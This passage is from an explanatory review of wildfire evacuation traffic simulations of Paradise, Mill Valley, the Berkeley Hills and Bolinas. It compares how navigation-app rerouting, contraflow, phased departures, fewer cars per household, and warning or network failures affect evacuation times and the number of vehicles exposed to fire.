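All the remaining tests combined rerouting with contraflow. In Paradise, the average trip took 13 minutes when departure times had a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, 15 minutes at 0.7 hours, 22 minutes at 0.4 hours and 35 minutes at 0.2 hours. (The paper also prints this list in reverse, but its main comparison confirms the order given here, with 15 minutes at 0.7 hours.) In Mill Valley, the average trip rose from 6 minutes at a standard deviation of one hour to 30 minutes at 0.3 hours.

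The two most sudden departure schedules in the Paradise simulations emptied the town at almost the same rate. Once every exit is full, people who leave sooner just wait on the road instead of at home. Leaving sooner may still be right if the house is about to burn, but a car in a line can burn too, and a household waiting at home can still receive new instructions. The lane calculation gives a similar threshold. When departure times have a standard deviation of 0.4 hours, departures peak at about 24,000 cars an hour, well above what even nine lanes can carry.

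These tests include no runs with fixed routes, so they don't show how the benefit of rerouting depends on how quickly people leave. In a very sudden evacuation, every exit may fill before the traffic data show a difference between them. Rerouting would then help less than in the main comparison.

Taking fewer cars helps when the exits are full but does little otherwise. With the most sudden departure in Paradise, leaving 5 percent of the cars at home cut the average trip from 35 to 31 minutes, and leaving half at home cut it to 16 minutes. The 5 percent result implies that each car left at home saves the other drivers more than an hour in total. Chen and colleagues estimate that the household leaving the car saves only about half a second. They compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off, and advise cities not to count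 on residents giving up their cars.

For the exit-closure test, they shut Pentz Road in Paradise and one of the outbound paths on East Blithedale in Mill Valley, at different times after the start. The average trips, in minutes, were:

| Time of closure | Paradise | Mill Valley |
|---|---|---|
| No closure | 15 | 16 |
| From the start | 24 | 25 |
| After 1 hour | 23 | 25 |
| After 2 hours | 26 | 26 |
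| After 3 hours | 28 | 28 |
| After 4 hours | 18 | 40 |
| After 5 hours | 17 | 19 |

Closing a road at the start of the evacuation does less harm than closing it partway through, even though the road is out of use for longer. Drivers who know about the closure from the beginning never join the line for that road, while those already waiting when a road closes have to turn around on a crowded street and take another route. The most harmful time for a closure comes an hour later in Mill Valley than in Paradise, probably because cars in Mill Valley were still backed up downtown after departures peaked.

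This result depends on rerouting, because a car with a fixed route to a closed exit would stay on the road in front of it. Chen and colleagues stress that drivers need to know about closures so that they don't head for a dead end. That information is available in the simulation, but a real app would first have to receive it.

The test was also milder than the Camp Fire, which closed several roads in the same morning. Police had already moved some drivers from Pentz Road to Clark Road when those drivers had to move again, to Neal Road or Skyway. From 11:30 a.m. until about 1 p.m., three of the four southern roads were blocked somewhere along their length. Repeated closures like these could make live information more valuable, but they could also leave the app with no open exit to suggest.

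### How well the model fits the real evacuation

Chen and colleagues compared the jams in their fixed-route run with the places where, according to the Los Angeles Times, people had died or abandoned cars. The two matched well on eastern Pearson Road, southern Pentz Road and Elliott Road, but did not match on the northern part of Skyway. NIST later found that upper Skyway had the largest cluster of abandoned cars, more than a third of the total, which makes the mismatch there more serious.

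The likely reason is that the model contains no fire. On upper Skyway, an early spot fire stopped the traffic, and a larger one then burned over it. Many of the drivers there had come from Pentz Road, looking for another way out. A traffic model can reproduce the jam at a stop sign from the map alone, but not a jam that began with flames across the road. Without fire in the model, the study also can't show how many vehicles the fire would have reached in each run. A shorter average trip usually means less exposure, but an app could also shorten the average by sending cars along the edge of the fire. The places where people died are also a weak test of the model, since most of the dead were not known to be on the road.

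The simulations also leave out congestion beyond the town, because cars vanish when they reach its edge and no background traffic slows the roads outside. Maranghides and colleagues found that congestion on Highway 99, in some cases more than nine miles from Paradise, slowed the evacuation significantly. Clark Road backed up from its four-way stop even though officers had reversed its lanes in town. The 15-minute average for contraflow is therefore far too optimistic for such a day, since nine lanes of cars would have reached the same few junctions sooner. Rerouting would also have helped Paradise less if the roads beyond two exits had jammed at the same time.

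The model also leaves out the people of Magalia, whose main route to safety runs through Paradise. Magalia had about 5,000 occupied homes. At two cars per home, the rate assumed for Paradise, they would have added about 10,000 vehicles to the 23,635, though fire blocked the way for many of them. An early report on the fire by the CITRIS Policy Lab (2019), a University of California policy group, had already presented an exploratory traffic simulation as a way to plan evacuations on a regional scale. NIST's findings about Magalia and Highway 99 support modeling the whole region.

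The model spreads cars evenly along the town's residential streets and draws each departure time without regard to where the driver lives. In the real evacuation, the fire and the first orders came from the east, so Pentz Road filled while Neal Road was still nearly empty. Early on, rerouted drivers can gain more when traffic is this uneven than when departures are spread evenly across the town. Later, the imbalance may hurt them if traffic from the east has already filled the western exits.

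SUMO moves a car along after it has waited 300 seconds at a blocked intersection, which also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this happens more often in dense jams. It therefore probably shortens trips most in the fixed-route run. Considered alone, this effect means the benefit of rerouting may be larger than they report.

Comparing the two extremes, complete information and none, has the opposite effect. Hardly anyone would sit for an hour behind a blocked intersection without trying another road, and in Paradise officers redirected thousands of people, who didn't need an app for that. At Clark and Pearson Roads, they sent southbound drivers west and westbound drivers south, so the two streams never crossed and neither had to wait for the other. Drivers who react to what they can see, or to an officer's signal, would do better than those in the fixed-route run.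 An app would therefore save less time, compared with what people already do, than the 62 minutes that rerouting saves in the simulation.

At the other extreme, every car had current data throughout. In the actual Paradise evacuation, the cell towers failed within about four hours of the first order, according to the Los Angeles Times. Chen and colleagues ran no case in between, so their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain if only 20 percent of drivers rerouted. In a town with four unequal exits, the first drivers to switch would probably gain the most per car, since they would find the empty road, but this is a guess from theory that these runs don't test.

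Later studies of the two towns have included some of the missing conditions. Models of Paradise have examined late warnings and drivers without phones, and a 2023 study of Mill Valley combined route guidance with an evacuation plan. Paradise's planners have concentrated on the roads. The town's *Evacuation Technical Memorandum* (2022) analyzes proposed changes to roads and intersections and lists temporary intersection modifications for use in an evacuation. Chen and colleagues had also prioritized road changes, based on their speed maps. These changes have a practical advantage over rerouting because reversed lanes and cleared intersections don't depend on working phones.

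## A simulation of the Berkeley Hills that varies the share of rerouting drivers

Zhao and Wong simulated a hypothetical wildfire evacuation of the Berkeley Hills, a steep residential area on the east side of San Francisco Bay. They tested it with no drivers rerouting, all drivers rerouting, and two shares in between, whereas Chen and colleagues tested only none and all in their simulations of Paradise and Mill Valley. Each time Zhao and Wong raised the share, the fire reached fewer vehicles and the area emptied sooner.

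### The fire and the cars

The evacuation zone has 7,438 households. Zhao and Wong had 44 percent of them leave in one vehicle, 43 percent in two and 13 percent in three, to match surveys of earlier California fires, for a total of 12,621 vehicles. They chose a bad case, a weekend morning when everyone is at home, and assumed that everyone obeys the evacuation order.

The fire starts at a transmission tower 0.9 miles northeast of the neighborhood. Fire spread among houses is hard to model, so Zhao and Wong fitted a growing ellipse to maps of the 1991 Oakland Hills Fire, which burned similar terrain nearby. The evacuation order goes out 15 minutes after the fire starts. Households leave between 20 and 60 minutes after the order, or earlier if the fire reaches them.

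Every car starts on the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Only drivers with live data can then change route, as often as every 10 seconds. In the baseline, 15 percent of vehicles reroute, because between 8 and 19 percent of the evacuees surveyed after each fire had followed GPS directions.

### Results for four rerouting shares

The table gives the peak number of exposed vehicles, the ETE and the exposed vehicle-hours. Exposed vehicle-hours are the total time that all vehicles spend inside the fire area, so ten cars there for half an hour count as five vehicle-hours.

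| Rerouting share | Peak exposed vehicles | ETE (hours) | Exposed vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 943 | 3.2 | 1,320 |
| 15% (baseline) | 782 | 2.9 | 954 |
| 50% | 381 | 2.1 | 279 |
| 100% | 86 | 1.2 | 35 |

The evacuation time estimate (ETE) falls by a little over a minute for each percentage point increase in the share of drivers who reroute, from 0 to 100 percent. Peak exposure falls by about 11 vehicles per point up to 50 percent and by about 6 per point after that. Raising the share to 50 percent therefore achieves most of the reduction in exposure, but raising it from 50 to 100 percent still shortens the ETE by almost an hour.

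The street network explains why the gains continue for so long. Three main streets lead down from the hills, and the straightest, Marin Avenue, is steeper than 30 percent in places. Drivers with fixed routes converge on these streets, and the worst jams form on the side streets that feed them. But many smaller streets also lead downhill to safety. A driver who takes one shortens the line on the main street for the drivers who stay there.

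In the run where 15 percent of drivers rerouted, those drivers made up less than 5 percent of the traffic on the most crowded roads. Most had already found another way down, so nearly everyone still in the jams lacked live data. Giving more of these people an app takes more cars out of the jams. In Cabannes's example with a highway and two arterials, more app use stopped helping at 18 percent because all three roads were then equally slow. The Berkeley Hills have many more streets to fill before that happens.

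When every driver reroutes, hardly any congestion remains. The last planned departure is 60 minutes after the order, and the last car is a mile beyond the evacuation zone at about 72 minutes. For 12,621 cars to leave home within 40 minutes and keep moving, the streets must carry about 19,000 cars an hour. That is the full capacity of ten lanes in this model, twice the number of lanes that lead south out of Paradise on an ordinary day. The main uncertainty in the result is whether the small streets of the Berkeley Hills could carry that much traffic in a real fire.

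Zhao and Wong tested only four shares of rerouting drivers. The best share could lie between 50 and 100 percent if the last drivers to get the app start to crowd the small streets.

### Losing the connection

Rerouting depends on a working data connection, so Zhao and Wong also cut it off 6 or 30 minutes after the order, with these results:

| Rerouting share | Connection | Peak exposed vehicles | ETE (hours) | Exposed vehicle-hours |
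|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Never lost | 782 | 2.9 | 954 |
| 15% | Lost at 30 minutes | 771 | 2.8 | 974 |
| 15% | Lost at 6 minutes | 979 | 3.1 | 1,430 |
| 50% | Never lost | 381 | 2.1 | 279 |
| 50% | Lost at 30 minutes | 474 | 2.1 | 411 |
| 50% | Lost at 6 minutes | 979 | 3.1 | 1,430 |

When 15 percent of drivers rerouted, losing the connection after 30 minutes made almost no difference. Zhao and Wong attribute this to the small number of rerouting drivers, many of whom were already on uncrowded streets. At 50 percent, the same failure raised peak exposure by 24 percent and exposed vehicle-hours by 47 percent, but the ETE stayed at 2.1 hours, so clearance time alone would not show the harm.

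Even so, the 30-minute result may be too favorable. Going by the planned departure times, only about a fifth of the cars have left home by then, yet the run keeps more than 80 percent of the reduction in peak exposure that 50 percent rerouting achieves with a working connection. The program calculates every car's first route at the start of the simulation, and it may keep updating the routes of cars still at home. If so, those cars would leave with directions that avoid the first jams. A real household that opened its app after the network failed would have no live traffic data.

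The two runs with a failure at 6 minutes have identical results, although one has more than three times as many drivers with live data. They should at least be similar, because no car is on the road at 6 minutes. Planned departures begin at 20 minutes, and the fire doesn't overtake the first car until minute 14. With no traffic to avoid, the app can only suggest the routes that are fastest on empty roads, which all the other drivers also have. Both runs therefore amount to an evacuation without rerouting.

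If both runs also used the same random numbers, their results would match exactly. The run with a share of 0 percent should then match them too, but it has 943 exposed vehicles instead of 979. It may have used different random numbers, or the table may contain a copying error. If chance is the cause, the 4 percent gap roughly shows how much the results vary, even though Zhao and Wong ran each scenario three times. Chance could also explain why, at 15 percent, peak exposure was slightly lower with a failure at 30 minutes than with none. It can't explain why peak exposure fell by half between 15 and 50 percent rerouting.

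### Rerouting compared with other measures

Zhao and Wong tested several other ways to speed up the evacuation or reduce exposure, all with 15 percent of vehicles rerouting:

| Measure | Peak exposed vehicles | ETE (hours) | Exposed vehicle-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 782 | 2.9 | 954 |
| One car per household | 245 | 1.8 | 129 |
| Short contraflow | 367 | 2.6 | 310 |
| Long contraflow | 209 | 1.7 | 84 |
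| Phased, 15 minutes apart | 173 | 2.9 | 188 |
| Phased, 30 minutes apart | 49 | 3.2 | 35 |
| Phased, 60 minutes apart | 80 | Over 4 | 40 |

The best strategy depends on the goal. Releasing the area's four zones 30 minutes apart gives the lowest peak exposure of any run, but the evacuation takes longer than doing nothing. Having every driver reroute leaves a few more vehicles exposed at the peak but empties the area two hours sooner. Total exposure in vehicle-hours is the same in both cases.

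The schedule accounts for much of the long clearance time in phased evacuations. With 60-minute intervals, the last zone starts leaving three hours after the first, so some households don't set out until almost four hours after the order. The roads are underused for part of that time. Some people who wait also leave too late to stay ahead of the fire, so exposure is higher than with 30-minute intervals.

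Short contraflow reverses lanes on the main downhill streets and ends at or just beyond the edge of the evacuation zone. It cuts peak exposure about as much as raising the rerouting share to 50 percent, but it saves much less time because cars back up again where the extra lanes end. Long contraflow extends the reversed lanes toward the highways, which reduces the ETE from 2.6 to 1.7 hours.

Even the two measures of exposure can rank strategies differently. Peak exposure, the largest number of vehicles in the fire area at once, is 173 with 15-minute phasing and 209 with long contraflow. But exposed vehicle-hours, the total time vehicles spend in the fire area, are more than twice as high with phasing.

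If each household takes only one car, there are 5,183 fewer vehicles on the roads. Raising the rerouting share from 15 to 50 percent requires about 4,400 more drivers to follow an app. In both cases, peak exposure falls by about one vehicle for every ten or eleven cars that stay at home or start rerouting. Both changes would be hard to bring about, because households that leave a car behind risk losing it and drivers who reroute have to trust unfamiliar directions in an emergency.

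Raising the share of rerouting drivers from zero to 15 percent cut peak exposure by 17 percent, while each of the measures in the table cut it by more than half from the baseline. These results don't support Zhao and Wong's claim that even 15 percent rerouting was far more effective than other potential strategies.

The study tested the measures separately, so their reductions can't simply be added together. If every household took one car, lines of traffic would be shorter and there would be fewer jams for an app to route drivers around. But with contraflow, live data could help more drivers find the reversed lanes.

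### How the assumptions affect the result

Drivers in the model get traffic data that is only seconds old, which largely prevents the swings between routes that stale data can cause. Fresh data matters most on small streets because they fill quickly. At 26 feet per car, a single lane 500 feet long holds 19 cars. If traffic enters at full capacity and can't leave at the other end, the lane fills in 36 seconds. An app that updates every 10 seconds can send the next drivers elsewhere before then. With updates every five minutes, nearly 160 cars could head for the street before the advice changed. The result for 100 percent rerouting is therefore probably the most optimistic of the four.

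The model also keeps every road open. Cars that the fire overtakes still reach safety, and no trees fall, although Zhao and Wong note that dense trees and brush line nearly all the area's streets. A fallen tree on a small street could trap the drivers an app had sent there. *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction* (2026), a paper on forecasting traffic during wildfire evacuations, warns that data on fire perimeters, road closures and evacuation orders may be incomplete, delayed or unavailable in a usable form.

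Zhao and Wong left out background traffic and people who evacuate from outside the ordered zone, so cars leaving the hills share the streets below only with other evacuees from the zone. In their contraflow runs, extending the reversed lanes beyond the zone saved almost an hour, which shows how much those streets matter. If ordinary traffic filled them, spreading cars over more routes down the hill would save less time, because the routes would all lead into the same congestion.

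As in the Paradise simulation, drivers without an app never leave a jammed street on their own, which probably makes rerouting look more effective than it would be in a real evacuation. The assumption that everyone is at home and leaves by car probably also overstates the benefit, because it creates more congestion for the app to relieve. If many residents were away, the evacuation would be faster and rerouting would help less.

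Zhao and Wong found steady improvement as the share of rerouting drivers rose from 0 to 100 percent, but they simulated a well-connected street network with nearly perfect information. The gain from 15 to 50 percent is large enough that some of it would probably remain with slower data and busier roads. How much is unknown, because they didn't vary those conditions together with the share.

### The city's own evacuation study

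*Evacuation Time Study* (Buddenhagen, 2025), by Berkeley's city manager, presents a simulation that the consulting firm KLD Associates made for the city. KLD's program assigns cars to routes as traffic develops and diverts some around heavy local congestion. KLD didn't vary the share of drivers who reroute, so its results can't directly confirm or refute Zhao and Wong's figures. But unlike their simulation, KLD's includes shadow evacuees, visitors, commuters and up to 48,000 vehicles passing through the area.

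KLD estimates that 90 percent of people in the North Berkeley Hills, the closest match to Zhao and Wong's evacuation zone, would get out within 1 hour 45 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, depending on the season and time of day. That is faster than Zhao and Wong's baseline of 2.9 hours, despite the additional traffic. One reason is that KLD assumed 1.14 cars per household, based on a survey of Berkeley residents, while Zhao and Wong assumed 1.7. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because KLD's leaves out the last 10 percent of evacuees and counts people as out once they leave the ordered zones, while Zhao and Wong's is the time until the last car gets a mile farther.

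Residents told KLD that they might need up to three and a half hours to get on the road, compared with a maximum of one hour in Zhao and Wong's baseline. In the North Berkeley Hills, this preparation time, not traffic, determined when the last car got out, so better routes would mainly reduce individual drivers' travel time.

Traffic matters more in a repeat of the 1923 Berkeley Fire, the worst in the city's history, which would require evacuating an area stretching from the hills into the flatter part of the city. KLD estimates that this would take 4 hours and 10 minutes around midday on a fall weekday. The estimate stays the same if residents leave home sooner, because the roads are already full. Rerouting could help only if some of the surrounding streets still had room.

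KLD found that evacuation times were shorter when cars spread out over all available streets than when they all used a few high-capacity roads, which supports the mechanism behind Zhao and Wong's results. The City of Berkeley's *Evacuation StoryMaps* (2025), a set of guides based on KLD's study, therefore advises residents to plan at least two routes from their homes. Knowing a second route could give drivers some of the benefit of rerouting without a phone, if they can tell which route traffic is moving on.

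Some homes have fewer usable routes out than a street map shows. The city identified 195 neighborhoods that have several ways out but only one viable exit, because the other streets are too narrow or have hairpin turns. These neighborhoods contain 3,715 residential parcels and lie mostly in the northern hills. Zhao and Wong reduced driving speeds by 20 percent to allow for narrow, hilly roads, but they gave every lane the same capacity of 1,900 cars an hour. If the small streets that take traffic off Marin Avenue in their model can't carry that many cars, rerouting would help less than they found.

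Zhao and Wong consider parked cars a major obstacle on the narrow streets, but KLD found that removing them would probably not get residents out much sooner, because drivers would reach the intersections faster and then wait there. According to Buddenhagen, replacing fixed-time signals with ones that respond to traffic could shorten evacuations by up to 13 percent.

*Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026), a simulation of the evacuation of Lahaina, Hawaii, also focuses on intersections. It optimizes how they handle traffic but doesn't test different shares of rerouting drivers. In preliminary runs where the network filled up completely, the optimization helped only marginally, and rerouting would probably help little in that situation too.

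City staff also compared KLD's traffic forecast for the 1923 scenario with the likely spread of the fire. They assumed that the evacuation order would go out an hour before the fire reached the city, whereas in Zhao and Wong's simulation the fire overtakes the first car after 14 minutes. Even with this longer warning, two and three hours after the order the fire is crossing roads that evacuees are still using. The city doesn't estimate how many cars the fire would overtake, so this result can't be compared with Zhao and Wong's figure of 782.

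The studies also reached different conclusions about phased evacuation. In the 1923 scenario, phasing increased the time needed to get 90 percent of people out by an average of 2 hours and 15 minutes, and in some cases it also delayed the people closest to the fire. Part of the delay comes from giving the last order later. KLD also assumed that half of the residents who receive only a warning and a fifth of those who receive no instructions leave anyway, filling roads that the first zone needs. The 94 percent reduction in peak exposure in Zhao and Wong's simulation depends on every zone waiting for its turn unless the fire arrives first.

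## Simulations in which warnings, phones or networks fail

A navigation app can change an evacuee's route only if a warning reaches the household while it still has a choice of roads, someone there has a car and a phone and opens the app, the cellular network works, and the traffic data is recent. For example, if 80 percent of drivers learn of a fire in time, 86 percent of those have a smartphone, 70 percent of those have a working network, and half of those follow an app, the rerouting share is 0.80 × 0.86 × 0.70 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. Zhao and Wong set this share directly in their Berkeley Hills simulations, but in a real fire it depends on every earlier step, and one burned cell tower can disrupt several of those steps.

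A phone can also help an evacuee both to leave sooner and to choose a road. An alert, a call or a social media post can bring news of the fire, which changes when cars depart, while route advice changes how they spread over the exits. If phone owners escape sooner than other people, this doesn't show that their apps found better routes, because they may have left earlier after hearing about the fire sooner.

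### How people learned of the Camp Fire

*Improving Our Understanding of Fire Evacuation and Displacement Effects* (Grajdura and Niemeier, 2022) reports a survey of 397 people who escaped the Camp Fire. A third answered in person, mostly at shelters, and the rest online, all within two months of the fire. On average, respondents learned of the fire at 8:00 a.m. and left at 9:33.

Forty-five percent of respondents first learned of the fire by noticing flames, embers or smoke, and 26 percent heard from someone in person. Another 17 percent got a call or text, and 7 percent found out online. Only 1 percent first learned of the fire from an official evacuation notice, and only 19 percent received such a notice at any time that day. The first cluster of official alerts centered on 9:11 a.m., when more than half had already left.

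Smartphone owners, 86 percent of the sample, learned of the fire 29 minutes earlier than non-owners of similar age, income and education. They also left 37 minutes earlier than non-owners who had learned of it at the same time, although the second estimate is less certain. In interviews, some people recalled checking Facebook, seeing that friends were in serious danger and deciding to go. Together, these estimates imply that owners left about an hour earlier. But only 56 respondents had no smartphone, and they may have differed from owners in ways the survey didn't measure, such as health.

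### A model in which phones only bring the warning

Grajdura and Niemeier used the survey to build an agent-based simulation of the Camp Fire. Each of its 200 agents gets an age, sex, income and other traits at random, in the proportions found in the survey. Two equations then set the agent's schedule, in minutes after 6:00 a.m. Apart from a negligible term for sex, the first is

awareness time = 150 + 30.4 (if 65 or older) − 28.0 (if income is at least $50,000) − 18.7 (if the agent has a smartphone) − 21.0 (if the agent saw the fire) − 3.4 (if someone brought the news in person)

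and the second is

departure time = 86.8 + 0.864 × awareness time + 35.7 (if a resident for 15 years or more) + 26.2 (if male) + 20.6 (if the agent received an official notice)

A smartphone therefore moves an agent's departure forward by about 16 minutes (0.864 × 18.7). That is much less than the hour the survey estimates imply, because the second equation has no term for phones.

The agent then takes the shortest path to the nearest shelter. If fire blocks the path, the agent looks for another shelter and route, and if fire blocks that route too, the model counts the agent as trapped. Agents with and without phones choose routes the same way, so the model tests the phone as a source of warning and not as a navigation aid. Grajdura and Niemeier also left out traffic congestion because Paradise had few exits and all were similarly jammed. Without congestion in the model, no agent could gain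 from avoiding a jam.

They ran the base case 499 times and then changed one condition at a time. Smartphone ownership varied from 0 to 100 percent, the delay in awareness from 30 to 120 minutes, and the share of agents with vehicles from 0 to 100 percent. A combined scenario had eight cases, with smartphones for 0 or 20 percent of agents, vehicles for 30 or 50 percent, and either no delay or a delay of one hour. The table gives the percentage of trips in each range of travel time, averaged over all cases in a scenario:

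| Scenario | Under 1 hour | 1–2 hours | 2–4 hours | Over 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 27.2 | 20.1 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Base case | 4.6 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 30.0 |
| Fewer or more smartphones | 8.9 | 59.0 | 26.1 | 6.0 |
| Delayed awareness | 9.6 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| Fewer or more vehicles | 4.9 | 35.4 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| Combined | 3.2 | 26.9 | 36.7 | 33.3 |

The report's abstract describes longer travel times in these scenarios, but the table shows them only in the combined scenario. When only phones or only awareness varied, the share of trips longer than four hours fell from 30 percent to about 6 percent.

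The loss of phones can hardly explain the difference from the base case. Taking away every smartphone would delay the average departure by about 14 minutes, and without congestion a delay affects the trip only if fire closes a road in the meantime. The two scenarios also have nearly the same results, although one delays awareness by up to two hours. Some other setting probably differed between them and the base case, perhaps the speed of the agents or the number on foot. The table therefore can't show how much a lost phone or a late warning adds to evacuation time.

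In most of the model's base runs, trips were fairly short but only 70 percent of agents reached a shelter. In a smaller group of runs, trips took much longer and 99.9 percent got there. Agents who took a long way around the fire were apparently more likely to survive than those who kept to a short route. Losing 30 percent of the agents is far worse than what happened in Paradise, partly because agents in the model can't wait out the fire in a parking lot, as some people did.

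In the combined scenario, the average agent finished the trip at 1:30 p.m., 44 minutes later than in the base case (12:46 p.m.). Based on the departure times that Grajdura and Niemeier list, about 38 of those minutes came from leaving later. The equations give the same figure, with about 26 minutes from the delay in awareness and 12 from the missing smartphones. The remaining six minutes or so came from slower trips. Trip times depended mainly on how many agents had vehicles, since the cases with 30 percent differed most from the base case, while several cases with 50 percent stayed close to it.

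In the model's base case, 89 percent of the earliest quarter of arrivals had smartphones, compared with 85 percent of the others. The agents had no navigation apps, and the difference arose because those with phones left earlier. An observer could easily mistake this for an effect of navigation apps.

### Losing live traffic data in Paradise

Soga, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Traffic Network Analysis and Communication Network Analysis at a Regional Scale*, tested the phone as a navigation aid in Paradise and as a source of warning in Bolinas, a small town on the California coast. The Berkeley team, which included Zhao of the Berkeley Hills study, linked three models:

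- A fire model gives the burning area at regular intervals. Fire can close roads, and in Bolinas it also makes people leave when it comes within a quarter of a mile.
- A communication model calculates how many people have heard of the evacuation order by each minute. It has seven channels, from fire radios to door-to-door visits, each with its own starting time, speed and share of the population.
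- A traffic model of the same queue type as in the Berkeley Hills study moves each car, once its household has left, to a destination outside the danger area.

For Paradise, the team took the spread of the Camp Fire from an existing simulation and added random spot fires ahead of the main front. About 21,600 vehicles leave Paradise and neighboring Magalia, 70 percent for Chico and the rest for Oroville. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the team simulated the roads all the way to these cities, so a jam outside Paradise can back up into the town.

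In the communication model, warnings take about four hours from the start of the fire to reach everyone in Paradise. Only about 10 percent of people are informed before 8:05 a.m., whereas most respondents to Grajdura and Niemeier's survey knew of the fire by 8:00. The model also assigns 70 percent of the population to social media, phone calls and the county's alert system. In the survey, calls, texts, online sources and official notices together accounted for about a quarter. These differences have little effect on the Paradise traffic results, because the team set the departure times separately. In the base case, 40 percent of households leave between 8:20 and 9:00, 45 percent in the next hour and 15 percent in the hour after that.

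Until 10:30 a.m., every driver gets a new route every five minutes. Then the cellular network fails, as it did in the real fire. After that, half of the remaining drivers find a new route every 30 minutes, on the assumption that some news still travels by word of mouth. Drivers can also go around a closure just ahead, and they learn within ten minutes that Neal Road has closed. Where Neal Road meets Skyway, they take whichever road has fewer cars within about 300 meters. In the comparison runs, the network never fails.

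The table gives averages over five runs, with hours counted from the evacuation order at 8:00 a.m. It includes two other measures for comparison.

| Scenario | 90 percent out of Paradise (hours) | 90 percent at destination (hours) | Peak exposed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live data until 10:30 (base case) | 5.39 | 7.58 | 1,667 |
| Live data throughout | 5.09 | 7.25 | 1,667 |
| Four outbound lanes on Skyway | 3.37 | 7.21 | 1,068 |
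| One car per household | 2.93 | 4.27 | 531 |

Keeping the network working cut the time needed to get 90 percent of vehicles out of town by 18 minutes. The p-value was 0.049, just under the common threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter 0.01 that Soga and colleagues used, so they don't count the result as statistically significant. Even if the gain is real, taking one car per household saved eight times as much time.

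The failure had a small effect partly because it happened late. By 10:30, more than 90 percent of the cars had left home, and the number of exposed vehicles had peaked half an hour earlier, so live data after 10:30 couldn't reduce the peak. In the Berkeley Hills runs, by contrast, a failure before anyone had left removed the whole benefit of rerouting.

Skyway carried nearly two-thirds of all vehicles, and after Neal Road closed at 11:00, almost everyone still in town had to use it. Its two lanes could each carry 1,900 cars an hour, but the traffic light at the Chico end was green for them only half the time, so only about 1,900 cars an hour could get through in total. An app couldn't have raised that limit. Extra outbound lanes got people out of Paradise two hours sooner, but because of the same bottleneck, people reached their destinations only about 20 minutes sooner.

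Soga and colleagues conclude that slower ways of spreading traffic news can be nearly as good as an app. This follows largely from their assumption that word of mouth gives half the drivers a sensible new route every half hour. They didn't test drivers who learn nothing after the network fails.

Live data may have mattered more for drivers whose route closed in front of them. In one run of the base case, about 150 vehicles couldn't find an acceptable way around the Neal Road closure, compared with 24 when the network kept working. The five-run averages differ even more, at 471 and 4, but they are less reliable than they look. The 4 and both evacuation times for the live-data runs are identical to the figures for another scenario, in which fire closes no side streets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The count also varies a great deal from run to run. The team adjusted the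 model until 200 to 300 vehicles had to stop and shelter, as interviews about the real fire suggested, but the average over five runs was 518.

### Late warnings in Bolinas

Bolinas has about 1,600 residents, several hundred visitors on a good weekend and only one road out. Soga and colleagues assumed 595 households with two cars each, plus 300 visitors' cars, or nearly 1,500 vehicles in total. One lane can carry that many in less than an hour, so if the road stays open, late departures are the main reason the evacuation takes longer.

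The team compared three states of the cellular network. When the network works, everyone in Bolinas hears about the evacuation order in less than two hours. This takes about four hours if a second fire elsewhere in the region halves the network's capacity, and about seven hours if the network fails completely.

Almost all of the extra time comes from knocking on doors. In the model, these visits start 65 minutes after ignition and reach 2.5 people a minute. The model's times are consistent with a population of about 1,500. With a working network, the visits must reach 5 percent of them, or 75 people, which takes 30 minutes. With a damaged network, they must reach 30 percent, or 450 people, which takes three hours. With no network, they must reach 60 percent, or 900 people, which takes six hours, and doubling the number of people knocking on doors would save three of those hours. In the Paradise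 model, door-to-door visits reach 44 people a minute.

Households leave 15 to 30 minutes after they hear of the order, or immediately if the fire gets close. Seeing the fire can therefore replace a missing alert, but only for people near it. In one scenario, a slow-moving fire gave people time to notice it, and 50 to 350 more vehicles reached safety. Visitors depend on the cellular network more than residents do, because they may not have signed up for local alerts and have no neighbors to warn them.

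As in the Paradise model, the team assumed that most people (75 percent) would normally get the news through social media, phone calls or alerts. If people in Bolinas instead learned of a fire as the surveyed Camp Fire survivors did, mostly by seeing it or from someone nearby, a network failure would delay fewer of them. But the survey is a poor guide to how many people a working alert system could warn, because the system largely failed on the morning of the Camp Fire and the survey leaves out the people who died.

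Losing the network doesn't affect route choice in these runs, because the team assumed that people know the few local roads well enough to find the best route every five minutes without a phone. The delay of up to five and a half hours therefore comes entirely from warning, while the 18 minutes in Paradise come entirely from routing. These figures can't show which use of a phone matters more, because they come from different towns and the first measures the time until everyone knows, while the second measures the time until 90 percent are out. To compare the two uses, a modeler would have to simulate the same town four times, with both working, each one failing alone, and both failing together.

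The combination of late warnings and navigation apps could matter because late warnings change the traffic an app has to handle. If 1,500 cars leave over seven hours, the road carries a little over 200 an hour and an app has no jam to avoid. In a larger town with several exits, slow warnings could also thin out traffic, but the last people to hear might find that fire had closed most exits. Live information about the remaining exits would then help them more than advice about congestion.

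### Damaged and blocked roads

In the Paradise simulation, each road link starts open and becomes "burning" when the fire reaches it. A burning side street then has a 15 percent chance of closing for an hour, for example because of a fallen tree or an abandoned car. The program gives a closed link an infinitely long travel time, so the next search for a route avoids it. Pentz, Clark and Neal Roads close at fixed times and stay closed, which is harsher than in the real fire.

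Raising the chance of road closure from 0 to 30 percent increased the time to get 90 percent of vehicles out of Paradise from 5.1 to 5.6 hours. Neither result differed significantly from the base case. A blocked side street usually has a detour, and the main exits already limited the flow. In one run with a 30 percent chance of closure, however, nearly 1,000 vehicles, about 5 percent of the total, had no acceptable route. In Bolinas, where the only road out passes flammable eucalyptus trees, a single closure trapped vehicles between the roadblock and the fire.

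Fire can also leave a road open but reduce the traffic it can carry. Lee and Ma (2022), in *Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Wildfire Evacuation in Damaged Transportation Settings*, model this for bridges in Santa Clarita, California. They simulate the spread of a fire, identify the bridges within its perimeter and use each bridge's deck material to estimate the damage. They then reduce the traffic capacity of each damaged stretch of road accordingly and simulate individual cars on the weakened network.

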